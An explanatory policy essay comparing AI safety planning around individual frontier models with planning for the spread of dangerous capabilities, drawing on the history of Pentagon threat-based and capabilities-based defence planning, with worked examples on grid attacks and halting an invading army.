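# Planning for the Spread of AI Capabilities Instead of for Specific Models

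## What is the difference between planning for a model and planning for a capability's spread?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build frontier models, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Most of these companies keep the finished model on their own servers, where customers can send it requests but cannot copy it. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that turn an input into an output), anyone can download, run and modify. Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, restricting access and protecting the weights from theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily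 than from a hosted one, and that a developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

Since September 2023, the larger developers have been publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. The developer might then protect the weights more tightly, block more kinds of request, or hold the model back until the safeguards are ready.

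Frameworks of this kind use model-specific planning, in which the developer decides on mitigations by assessing a single model or its own models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "model-level governance" for a similar idea, measures that draw on a model's capability profile. The alternative is to plan for diffusion, the process by which a capability becomes available to more actors through any model or route. Planning for diffusion means deciding on mitigations by forecasting when a capability will be widely available, whoever supplies it.

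### From a new model to a blackout

Suppose a developer trains the first model that can help a novice hack a power grid. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps from there to a disaster. The capability diffuses, or spreads to various users, and one of them uses it against a utility. The attack succeeds and part of the grid goes down, which the paper calls the initial harm. The wider impact follows, including hospitals without power, lost business and perhaps deaths. State attackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. Bernardi and colleagues worry about the same ability in the hands of small groups such as terrorists, who may fear retaliation less than a state does.

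Intervention is possible at each step. The paper calls measures that act on development and diffusion "capability-modifying". For example, a developer can decline to build the ability, train the model to refuse, or offer the ability only through a monitored service. The paper calls everything later in the chain "adaptation", which means reducing the expected harm while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements on prosecuting cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance because the utility has already found and patched its flaws. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, and the paper's examples include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

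Model-specific planning focuses mainly on development and diffusion. Planning for a capability's spread focuses mainly on use, initial harm and impact, because it assumes that the capability will eventually spread. The division isn't strict, since someone who forecasts rapid spread may also want to slow it down to lengthen what Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when we know a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available.

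When the grid-hacking model first appears, model-specific planning works much better because there is only one supplier. If the developer finds the ability in testing, it can withhold the model or add safeguards, and that one decision covers every grid in the world, including those whose operators have never heard of the model. The protection is imperfect, since users find prompts that get around refusals and thieves may steal the weights. A filter that stops attackers from probing a control system will probably also block some of the engineers who maintain it. Even so, nothing a utility could do in the model's first week would be nearly as effective.

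Planning for diffusion offers very little protection on that first day. Utilities do learn from the new model that the ability exists and that others will probably have it before long, so they can start separating their control systems from their office networks, setting up offline backups and rehearsing a restart. Hardly any of this will be finished quickly, and nobody can be sure how well it will work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most such resilience measures are against AI-related harms, although they count cybersecurity incident response among the more mature ones.

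### Why a fixed level gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Whether the first developer's advantage lasts depends on what the policy is trying to control. Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is defined by whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI has a frontier target, and it can watch the few largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is defined by one level of ability, such as Toner's example of being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The grid doesn't become safer because a newer model is more advanced, and Toner writes that anyone hoping to keep that fixed level of ability out of circulation is "in for a bad time".

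The reason is economic, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give it a simple form. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and *p* the performance of the model that results. Then

*p = f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips raise the first function and better algorithms raise the second, so the whole curve shifts upward year by year. Hold *p* constant and the shift means that the same performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Hold *i* constant and the same money buys more performance, the performance effect. Both happen at once. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, dangerous ones included, and smaller developers reach it later at a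 fraction of the cost.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar and the cost of a frontier training run rises by a factor of 3.5. But the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. These are running costs and the dashboard's are training costs, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful figure. The fall may also look steeper than it is, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and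 tend to be brittle elsewhere.

Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Controlling uranium works because a bomb takes a lot of it, along with a large enrichment plant. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would have to watch more and more people, until they had to suspect anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying indefinitely to keep a fixed AI capability from spreading would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. She doesn't extend the argument to frontier targets, or to the risk that AI systems escape human control.

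There is a complication in how one measures ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare developers whose spending grows exponentially with developers on a constant budget, who benefit only from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right, they prove that the gap between the two eventually closes. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the task a model can complete, the gap can persist or widen. (For well-behaved measures of this kind it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow indeed.)

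Developers on the constant budget still gain effective compute every year, so in this model they eventually reach any fixed level that the leaders have passed, whatever happens to the gap. If breaking into a badly defended power utility takes a fixed level of skill, their models would eventually be able to do it. But if utilities use the newest models to find and fix their own flaws, an attacker may need to keep pace with the frontier, and a lasting gap would favour the defender. Toner accepts that this kind of defence can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of adapting.

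### When a rival catches up, and when anyone can download it

Some months later, a rival trains a model that is just as good at attacking grids. Under model-specific planning, the process starts again, with the rival testing its own model against its own thresholds, if it has any. The first developer's safeguards still work on its own model, but a user it turns away can now try the rival's, so the public is only about as safe as the more careless company makes it. Bernardi and colleagues expect companies' decisions to vary more as the number of developers grows. They expect some companies to leave safeguards off because safeguards make the product worse, and some countries to allow this. Under planning for diffusion, the rival's model changes the forecast. A third supplier is now probably closer than anyone had assumed, so the work on the grid continues to a tighter deadline.

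Then somebody prepares to publish the weights of a model with the same ability. Model-specific planning still matters for one more important decision, because the developer can test the model and keep it private, or train it without the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Once the weights are public, no company sees the requests, and a capable attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. From then on, the grid's protection comes mostly from work that utilities have already done. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, which is little time to rebuild an electricity system's defences. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or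 the overhaul too hard.

Sometimes the ability will arrive without a new model, which that sequence doesn't allow for. Goemans and colleagues describe how a user can get more out of an unchanged model by giving it more computing power to work through each problem, or by building software around it that supplies tools and coordinates several copies. An open-weight model that couldn't threaten the grid when its developer tested it might be able to a year later, with more computing power or better software. They argue that model-level governance depends largely on closed models staying ahead of open ones, and these gains shrink that lead. They also acknowledge that many of the striking demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models, which suggests that the model is still the best place to intervene, and they want to supplement model-level measures rather than replace them.

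### What triggers a mitigation, who carries it out and what it acts on

Choosing between planning for a model and planning for a capability's spread involves three questions: what triggers a mitigation, who carries it out, and what it acts on. People who argue about these approaches often treat the three as a single choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate two of them for legislation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Critics objected that as computing got cheaper, this fixed number would cover models far behind the frontier, and legislators added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. In Toner's terms, the bill was meant to cover a frontier target, but its computing threshold set a fixed one.

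Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law apply to companies, for example to any that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They add that a law triggered by a model need not regulate only that model. It could apply to any company that has trained one sufficiently large model, and then regulate that company's conduct in general, including how it screens for employees who might sabotage it.

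The same mixing is possible for the power grid, as four possible measures show.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who carries it out | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking requests for help with grid attacks | A test of one model | The developer | That model |
| Giving utilities early access to find their own flaws | A test of one model | The developer and the utilities | The grid's software |
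| Separating control systems from office networks | A forecast of wide availability | The utilities | The grid |
| Delaying an open-weight release until utilities have patched | A forecast of wide availability | The developer | The spread of the capability |

The two kinds of planning differ only in what triggers action. Early access for utilities counts as model-specific planning even though all the repairs happen at the utilities, and the delayed release counts as planning for diffusion even though the whole burden falls on one developer. A critic who shows that refusals fail on open-weight models has therefore found a weakness in one row of the table, but has not yet shown that testing individual models is a poor way to decide when to act.

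The choice of who carries out a measure matters most once the capability has spread beyond the companies that a regulator can easily list. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their own proposal may fall short in that case. If models well behind the frontier could help many people cause mass harm, they think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own. But they say they have no very good answer for everything behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. The one measure they call amply justified in that world is a massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Much of that work would fall to organisations that have never trained a model, such as electricity companies.

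## What did defence planners mean by threat-based and capabilities-based planning?

Military planners debated a similar choice long before AI companies existed. Ships and aircraft take years to build and serve for decades, so a defence ministry must choose what to buy well before it knows which wars it will fight. Under threat-based planning, the ministry builds its forces around one or a few specified enemies and wars, while under capabilities-based planning it builds them to cope with a wide range of possible enemies and circumstances, within a budget. For defence planners, a "capability" is usually something their own forces can do, such as stopping an invasion, whereas in the AI debate it is usually something a dangerous model can do.

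### One enemy big enough to stand for the rest

For nearly four decades, starting with Robert McNamara's time as US Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, the Pentagon planned around bounding threats. A bounding threat is one so demanding that forces able to meet it can supposedly meet all the others. Paul Davis explains in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), a study from the research organisation RAND, that planners expressed the threat as one or two point scenarios. A point scenario is a single, fully specified war, with a named enemy, a set number of days' warning, dates for mobilisation and attack, and a list of the units on each side. Planners based their requirements on what it would take to win that war.

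Davis calls the method "a trick, a shortcut", and thinks it served reasonably well for many years. The defence secretaries who used it knew that the forces would fight wars quite unlike the scenario. It worked because the Soviet Union was an enormous and varied threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so preparing to fight it meant buying some of almost everything.

The Soviet Union was also predictable. Henry (2005), then a senior Pentagon policy official, recalls in *Defense Transformation and the 2005 Quadrennial Defense Review* that planners could project the Soviet threat decades ahead because both sides' forces developed along fairly stable lines.

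Threat-based planning had drawbacks even during the Cold War. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), planners tended to assume they knew far more about a future war than they did. They treated smaller threats as less important and expected forces built to fight the Soviets to handle them. They also often neglected unusual ways a war with the Soviets might unfold.

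Not everyone in the Pentagon planned this way. Henry traces the threat-based system to McNamara, but Walker argues in the Army War College paper *Capabilities-Based Planning* (2005) that McNamara's 1961 budgeting system began with much the same principles that the Pentagon rediscovered forty years later. When restructuring the nuclear force, McNamara's analysts compared how much damage alternative forces would inflict and suffer in several scenarios. Davis gives a similar example from 1967. The Strat-X study evaluated nuclear forces by how many warheads would reach their targets, a measure that was valid across many different wars.

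### Two regional wars replace the global one

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Pentagon lost its bounding threat. In *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, Les Aspin (1993), Bill Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, set a new standard that the United States, with its allies, should be able to fight and win two major regional conflicts that broke out at nearly the same time. He argued that if American forces were busy in one region, an aggressor in another might be tempted to take advantage. Forces big enough for two wars would also be a hedge against a single enemy that turned out to be stronger than expected.

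According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the early analysis pointed to a larger force than Clinton's budget could cover, so Aspin first proposed winning one war while only holding off the enemy in the other. He adopted the two-war standard after critics attacked that plan.

The Cato Institute notes that the two illustrative cases were a rearmed Iraq attacking Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and North Korea invading the South. In 1990 Colin Powell, the most senior US military officer, had suggested more generic wars called "East" and "West", but Davis reports that Aspin rejected them as too abstract. Despite cautions in Aspin's review, planners soon treated Iraq and North Korea as the new bounding scenario. During the 1990s they assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely to exist, which kept the scenario demanding enough to justify the forces.

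Aspin also kept the old assumption about smaller conflicts, arguing that forces fit for another Gulf War, or two, would be more than adequate for anything less. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1993) questioned this, citing Bosnia, Somalia and Cambodia as better examples of the conflicts to come. These doubts proved at least partly right. Henry writes that by 1997 the Pentagon had learned from Somalia, Bosnia and the Rwandan genocide that it might need capabilities that a major regional war would not require.

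Setting an upper limit on the size of the threat was the wrong approach, or at least not enough, because a small force may give no warning, while someone will notice an enemy assembling a huge army. Davis observed that the Soviet Union was averse to risk and had no interest in nuclear war, and that America's allies against it were strong and reliable. The "rogue states" and terrorists of 2002 had much smaller forces, but he judged them harder to predict and more willing to use weapons of mass destruction. He found it ironic that people accused the Pentagon of planning for the worst case, because its scenarios were severe about some things, such as the number of enemy tanks, but very optimistic about others, such as having well-stocked bases nearby.

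### From who might attack to how they might attack

In the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld announced a move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model, which would focus on how an adversary might fight rather than on who it might be or where the war might occur. His department argued that nobody could know with confidence which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the means an attacker might use, including surprise, deception and methods that avoid American strengths.

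The report came out on 30 September 2001, but officials had largely completed it before the attacks of 11 September. Rumsfeld presented the attacks as confirming its direction, particularly its emphasis on homeland defence and surprise.

The change from threat-based to capabilities-based planning was only partial. The Department of Defense stopped tailoring its forces to Northeast and Southwest Asia, where its standard planning had assumed two wars would take place. But it still wanted to be able to defeat attacks in any two theatres in overlapping periods, and to win decisively in one of them. It also wanted to defend the United States, use forces based abroad to deter attacks, and run a limited number of smaller operations.

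### Davis's definition

The review named the new approach and described it broadly but didn't offer much of a method. Davis tried to supply one in a study published the following April. By his definition, planners who use the capabilities-based approach accept that the future is uncertain, aim for forces that can handle a broad range of present-day challenges and circumstances, and stay within an economic framework. The National Research Council, which found no official government definition in 2005, used his. So did a defence research group run by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Walker.

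The definition has three parts. Uncertainty comes first because Davis regards it as fundamental and thinks planners had been ignoring it. The range of challenges matters because forces have to deal with many possible problems, some well beyond the obvious threats of the day. The economic framework rules out preparing for everything, since planners could otherwise use uncertainty about the future to justify buying any weapon.

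He also insists on measuring capability by the missions forces can carry out, such as defeating an armoured invasion, rather than by inputs such as tanks or aircraft. Carrying out a mission requires the weapons, people, supplies and command system to work together.

### From a list of worries to a budget

Davis's method begins with a long list of plausible conflicts, each described by little more than its name. His own list has fifteen, including Iraq, North Korea, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, an intervention in "the next Kosovo" and an attack on Latin American drug lords. The list is meant to stretch the imagination, and he acknowledges that it isn't much use for analysis.

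Planners then look for difficult military tasks that recur across the list, which Davis calls operational challenges. He suggests seven, including stopping an invading army quickly, destroying vehicles that carry missiles with mass-casualty warheads, and halting the killing in a small conflict. He leaves out tasks that will get done anyway. For example, he writes that it would be silly for the Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the air force to win control of the air.

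Each challenge then needs examining under many different assumptions. Davis groups these into six kinds:

- the political and military setting, including who is allied with whom and how much warning there is
- each side's objectives and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces fight, given their training and morale
- terrain and weather
- whatever else the model takes for granted, such as how fast armies move

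All the possible combinations make up a "scenario space", and a point scenario is a single point in it. Davis thinks planners were wrong to assume that they could work out what forces were needed from one war scenario in the Persian Gulf and one in Korea. If planners assume ample warning and secure bases in both scenarios, they leave most of the space unexplored.

Analysts then test possible forces, mission by mission, across that space to map the circumstances in which each force would succeed, struggle or fail. This can take thousands or even millions of cases, so the models have to be simple. In an earlier study, *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*, Davis and Carrillo ran tens of thousands of cases on a spreadsheet. Davis concedes that simple models can be simplistic, and wants analysts to check them against detailed simulations, war games and real-world evidence.

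Finally, somebody has to choose. Davis treats this as balancing a portfolio and illustrates it with a scorecard of invented numbers. The existing force scores 5 out of 10 on each of four criteria, which cover two classes of war, the management of the force, and the reassurance of allies and deterrence of enemies. A package of small smart bombs would raise the weighted average to 6.2 for $50 million. An extra squadron of F-22 fighters would also raise it to 6.2, but for $600 million. The bombs go to the top of the list. (Davis divides each option's total score by its cost, though the gain over the existing force would be a better measure of value at the margin. The order comes out the same either way.)

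The ranking depends on the weights and on what the country already owns. If it had no F-22s, for example, the first squadrons might be exceptionally valuable. Davis therefore recommends repeating the exercise from about three respectable points of view and looking for options that do well under all of them. One might be that of an official worried about next year's crisis, and others might be more concerned with a major war in the distant future. He doubts that any formula can settle how much of a capability is enough. Probabilities don't settle it either, since some wars may be unlikely because the United States is prepared for them.

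### Stopping an army within 100 kilometres

Davis's main worked example is stopping an invading army quickly. He sets an illustrative goal of halting it within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait, using only air and missile strikes. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 km a day, so it would cover that distance in one to two and a half days.

The defender's aircraft may not be able to attack until they have destroyed or got around the enemy's air defences. If that takes a single day, the fastest army will have advanced 100 km before the first strike. So the command system, surveillance and strike forces must all be ready essentially on the first day of the war, or something must slow the army down while they build up.

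A small calculation with Davis's variables makes the point more precisely. Suppose the army advances at *V* km a day and stops once it has lost *Z* armoured vehicles. The defender has *N* "shooters" on the first day, each equivalent to one F-16 fighter, and *R* more arrive every day. Air defences keep them all out of action for the first *T* days, after which each destroys *k* vehicles a day. The army halts at the time *t* when the losses reach *Z*:

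*k* [*N*(*t* − *T*) + ½*R*(*t*² − *T*²)] = *Z*

By then it has advanced *D* = *Vt*. In Davis's favourable case, the army moves at 35 km a day, perhaps because bombing has closed bridges and passes, and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. The defender has 100 shooters, gains 12 more a day, and needs one day to deal with the air defences. Each shooter destroys four vehicles a day. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. Its distances are rounded and come from the equation above, not from Davis's own model.

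| Assumption changed | Approximate halt distance |
|---|---|
| None (favourable case) | 105 km |
| The army moves at 70 km a day | 210 km |
| The army stops only after losing 3,000 vehicles | 220 km |
| Air defences hold out for five days | 225 km |
| Reinforcements arrive twice as fast | 95 km |
| Twice as many shooters are present on the first day | 75 km |
| Each shooter destroys twice as many vehicles | 70 km |

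Even the favourable case only just about meets the goal, and any one of the three setbacks roughly doubles the distance. Doubling the number of shooters already in place cuts the distance by about 30 km, but doubling the rate of reinforcement cuts it by only about 10 km because most reinforcements arrive too late to matter. Davis likewise concludes that the goal is feasible but challenging, and depends on a combination of things going right.

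The defender's job hardly depends on who the enemy is. It is the same whether the 1,000 vehicles are a fifth of a large, poorly motivated army or half of a smaller, determined one. A planner who had counted only the total divisions needed to beat Iraq could easily have missed the importance of the first day.

Davis then works out what the Pentagon should buy or change. He breaks the mission into four components that must all succeed: deploying forces and supplies, setting up command and surveillance, suppressing or avoiding air defences, and attacking the moving army. He deliberately words the third loosely so that planners can compare stealth aircraft, long-range missiles and direct attacks on the air defences as ways of doing it. For command, he proposes measuring how long it takes after a usable warning to get a good joint headquarters running. Earlier work had suggested that the main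 obstacles there were organisational, which counting tanks would not reveal. The 2001 review therefore called for standing headquarters that would exist before any crisis.

### Why Davis called the contrast a "red herring"

Davis warns against describing the old way of planning as "threat-based". He calls the comparison a "red herring", because capabilities-based planning is also deeply concerned with threats. He points out that nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere, and his own list of worries names many countries. He objects to dependence on one bounding threat, expressed as one or a very few point scenarios.

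Others who took up his approach agreed. The National Research Council blamed the point scenarios more than the use of threats, and thought it obvious that planners should consider a range of specific threats. Walker reports that the five-nation research group held the same view. Yet Rumsfeld's department had put the misleading contrast in the foreword of its review, and Henry was still using it in 2005.

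Davis would keep concrete scenarios, because serious planning needs their detail and people worry harder and come up with better ideas when the war they are planning for seems real. Problems start when an organisation forgets that the scenarios are only examples.

Davis had seen this happen. In 1979 he was the lead author of a Pentagon study of possible conflicts in the Persian Gulf, where the United States then had almost no forces. The study led to ships loaded with equipment and stationed in advance, faster sealift and a new rapid-deployment headquarters, all useful in many different wars. Davis and his colleagues regarded particular scenarios with "explicit disdain", but they needed one to illustrate their briefings and used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the illustration changed to the defence of Iran, and for years much of the Pentagon's work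 concentrated on that instead. In 1990 Iraq did invade Kuwait. Davis, who is not a neutral witness, traces the capabilities the United States used in the war that followed to decisions made a decade earlier.

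## Why was capabilities-based planning criticised, and do the criticisms apply to AI?

Rumsfeld's policy lasted about eight years. In 2009 his successor, Robert Gates, turned the Pentagon's attention to "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations", and planners again relied heavily on scenarios about specific countries. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), capabilities-based planning had attracted zealous critics throughout. They complained that it took the enemy out of strategy, helped justify expensive weapons and distracted the Pentagon from the wars it was already fighting. Others found that nobody could define it properly, or that it needed more analysis than anyone could do.

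Some of these criticisms may also apply to planning for the spread of AI capabilities. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has seriously applied the defence method to AI, and they use Davis's work to ask what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. They don't compare planning around one model with planning around one enemy, an analogy that holds better in some places than in others.

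### One word for the goal, the task and the tool

Rumsfeld's 2001 review started the confusion about the word "capability" by using it both for the means an adversary might employ and for what American forces would need in response. People in the Pentagon also used it for an objective such as taking a hill, for the manoeuvres involved in taking it, and for the infantry company that would carry them out. In 2004 officials tried to agree on one definition, but the result mentioned effects, standards, conditions, means, ways and tasks, and did little to clear up the confusion. Within a few years most parts of the department could say they were doing capabilities-based planning, but they weren't necessarily doing the same thing.

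Davis's solution of measuring capability by missions helps a lot but leaves an accounting problem. A Predator drone can both watch a target and strike it, and there is no obvious way to divide its cost between the two missions.

In AI policy, the word "capability" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean a score on a test. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, cites a benchmark on which frontier models were already outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists by 2025, and adds that the benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. It can also mean what a particular person could do with the model's help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares this to a ladder. Every would-be attacker starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies a few more, and the attacker still has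 to find the rest. The same model might take a group with a laboratory and a trained biologist to the top while leaving a lone novice near the bottom. Mengesha and colleagues use the word for something a government can do in response, such as containing a model that is already in use.

This criticism applies to AI too. A forecast that open-weight models will match today's best test score within a year doesn't establish when a novice will be able to black out a city. Anyone planning for diffusion has to specify who would have the capability, what they could do with it and what else they would need. Developers face a similar problem. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a model's capabilities "an imperfect proxy for risk", although they think the proxy is useful because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk.

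### Planning without a named enemy

In Davis's example of the invading army, the defender's task hardly depended on who the invader was. Pietrucha (2015), in USNI News's *Capabilities-Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy*, thinks capabilities-based planning was a disaster. His example of good planning is AirLand Battle, a doctrine for defeating the Red Army and its allies in Central Europe, which the US Army unveiled in 1981 after four years of work. The Army had studied the terrain, the approaches, and the enemy's doctrine and supply system, and it used this knowledge in deciding what to buy, how to train and where to station its troops. Under capabilities-based planning, he argues, planners treated the enemy as a set of weapons without allies, objectives or a preferred way of fighting, on "a flat, featureless Earth".

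Pietrucha illustrates the danger with a short-range stealth fighter. Such an aircraft made good sense in Europe in 1990 because NATO had plenty of airfields, many of them hardened against attack. Distances in the Pacific are enormous, and he considers Okinawa the only viable base for flying short-range fighters against China. Chinese missiles could destroy it. In the Pacific, he would put range and payload well ahead of stealth and would probably choose a bomber. A planner who asks only whether stealth fighters are good in general would miss these differences between theatres.

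Pietrucha similarly argues that advanced technology developed with no particular opponent in mind deters almost nobody. His examples of those it failed to deter after 2001 include al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea. By contrast, he says, NATO deterred the Soviet Union because it had visibly prepared to defend Europe and was ready to use nuclear weapons if it began to lose.

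That list isn't very good evidence. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, five years after Gates had gone back to named threats, and Pietrucha accepts that nobody can tell who might have been deterred. AirLand Battle is also an awkward example for him, because the army it produced fought Iraq in the desert and never fought in Central Europe. The F-117, his example of a stealth fighter that suited Europe, was also used against Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses the same aircraft to argue the opposite case. Nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's 1989 Senate confirmation hearing for Secretary of Defense, yet he soon had to fight it, with weapons that one of his predecessors had started in the 1970s. Apparently, detailed planning against one demanding enemy can produce forces that also work against another.

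His fighter example is stronger, but it is a better criticism of Rumsfeld's review than of Davis. Davis wanted planners to vary terrain, warning time and access to bases, and a short-range fighter would do badly in every case where missiles had closed the runways.

CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a 2017 essay, goes further and calls the dispute largely false. Like Davis, it holds that both schools assess threats and differ only in how many they examine. Threat-based planning, strictly defined, meant preparing for two particular invasions, one by Iraq and one by North Korea, and hardly anyone wanted to return to that. Neither invasion happened, and it was the United States that invaded Iraq. The essay attributes much of the confusion to the 2001 review's poor description of capabilities-based planning, and considers the term beyond rescue. It proposes debating instead how to divide money between gaps that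 planners can already see and needs that may only appear later.

Official strategy soon returned to named enemies. The 2018 National Defense Strategy gave special emphasis to China and Russia. CSIS's *Defense Outlook 2018* (2018) calls this the right priority but doubts that the Pentagon could shift resources away from the Middle East and North Korea. The last three presidents had each hoped at some point to concentrate on great powers, and the commentary's writer had worked on each attempt.

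In *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, a RAND study, Cohen (2018) checked 66 predictions from American defence reviews since the end of the Cold War. Forty came true, 12 were partly true, eight were false and six were too recent to judge. This is a respectable record, but the reviews didn't mention most of the events that determined where American forces went, such as the September 11 attacks, the insurgency in Iraq and the rise of the Islamic State. In 2012 the Obama administration shifted its focus towards Asia, assuming that Europe could largely look after its own security. Russia invaded Ukraine about two years later. Cohen concludes that the United States should build forces that can do many things decently and change them gradually.

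A similar disagreement exists in AI security. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants AI companies to know much more about particular attackers. Intelligence agencies have secret information about how hostile groups try to obtain dangerous weapons, and companies can see suspicious requests to their models, but they have no permanent channel for combining the two. She proposes a centre where staff with security clearances would do this, starting with biological risks, so that companies could design better tests and filters. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends a "threat-based" approach borrowed from computer security. Defenders in that field use ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' known techniques, to imitate particular groups and look for gaps in their own protection.

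In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) examine how AI is changing the technical environment "rather than specific threats". They work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They argue that it is often easier to warn about a class of threats than to work out exactly how someone would create one of them. They also worry that a list of separate dangers would suggest that dealing with each in turn is enough.

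Which approach is more useful probably depends on how far a capability has spread. While one company hosts the only dangerous model, intelligence about a particular group may well help the company improve its filters. That advantage disappears once the weights are public. Deterrence also becomes harder, because it only works on attackers who expect the victim to identify them. Generous and colleagues point out that AI could help people make cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are very difficult to trace. Naming an enemy in advance wouldn't solve that problem. Planners can still meet much of Pietrucha's objection without guessing a name, by describing the kinds of attacker they expect and what each kind wants and lacks.

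### "Really big weapons programs"

Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense whom Pietrucha quotes, said "capabilities-based planning" meant that the Pentagon no longer knew who the enemy was but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". Planners can justify almost any weapon if it only has to be useful in some imaginable war.

Davis had tried to prevent this by including a budget in his definition, but the Pentagon was less strict. Cohen reports that the 2001 review cut none of the programmes that Rumsfeld and Gates later cancelled as outdated, including the Crusader heavy artillery system. In 2006 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that since nobody could describe the world of 2025, the United States should hedge by developing a broad range of capabilities. Cohen takes this to mean that the Pentagon had to try to do everything.

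But planners can inflate a named threat just as easily, as they did with Iraq and North Korea in the 1990s. In 2010, after Gates had changed course, an outside panel lacked the staff for its own detailed modelling. It adopted the force sizes of 1993 as a minimum, arguing that the world had only become more dangerous since. One critic complained that the panel wanted more of nearly every weapon. Cohen finds that most reviews had little effect on budgets under Clinton, Bush or Obama, and he blames politics more than any planning method.

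Burke's suspicion is worth remembering when people propose ways to prepare for AI. Generous and colleagues argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, so the only way to find out is to try. They recommend that the national laboratories build a large "AI Factory for Defense Science". They may be right, but their argument would justify a computer of almost any size, and they work with one of those laboratories, which also funded the paper.

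Planning for diffusion has the same weakness, because nearly any spending on hospitals, power grids or software could make society more resilient to something. Mengesha and colleagues expect a broad set of scenarios to generate far more demands than a government could afford. They suggest favouring measures that help in many futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. But they acknowledge that their ratings only rank measures and don't show how to allocate resources, which would still require Davis's economic framework. The opposite danger is that nothing gets built. Generous and colleagues note that governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

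### Putting out the fire or buying flood insurance

By the mid-2000s, the Pentagon was fighting two long wars while trying to transform itself for future ones. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared the office of the Secretary of Defense to someone who buys flood insurance when their hilltop house is on fire. James Mattis, then a Marine general and later Secretary of Defense, suggested that the military may have lost public support when it stopped talking about threats, because people are reluctant to pay for vague "capabilities".

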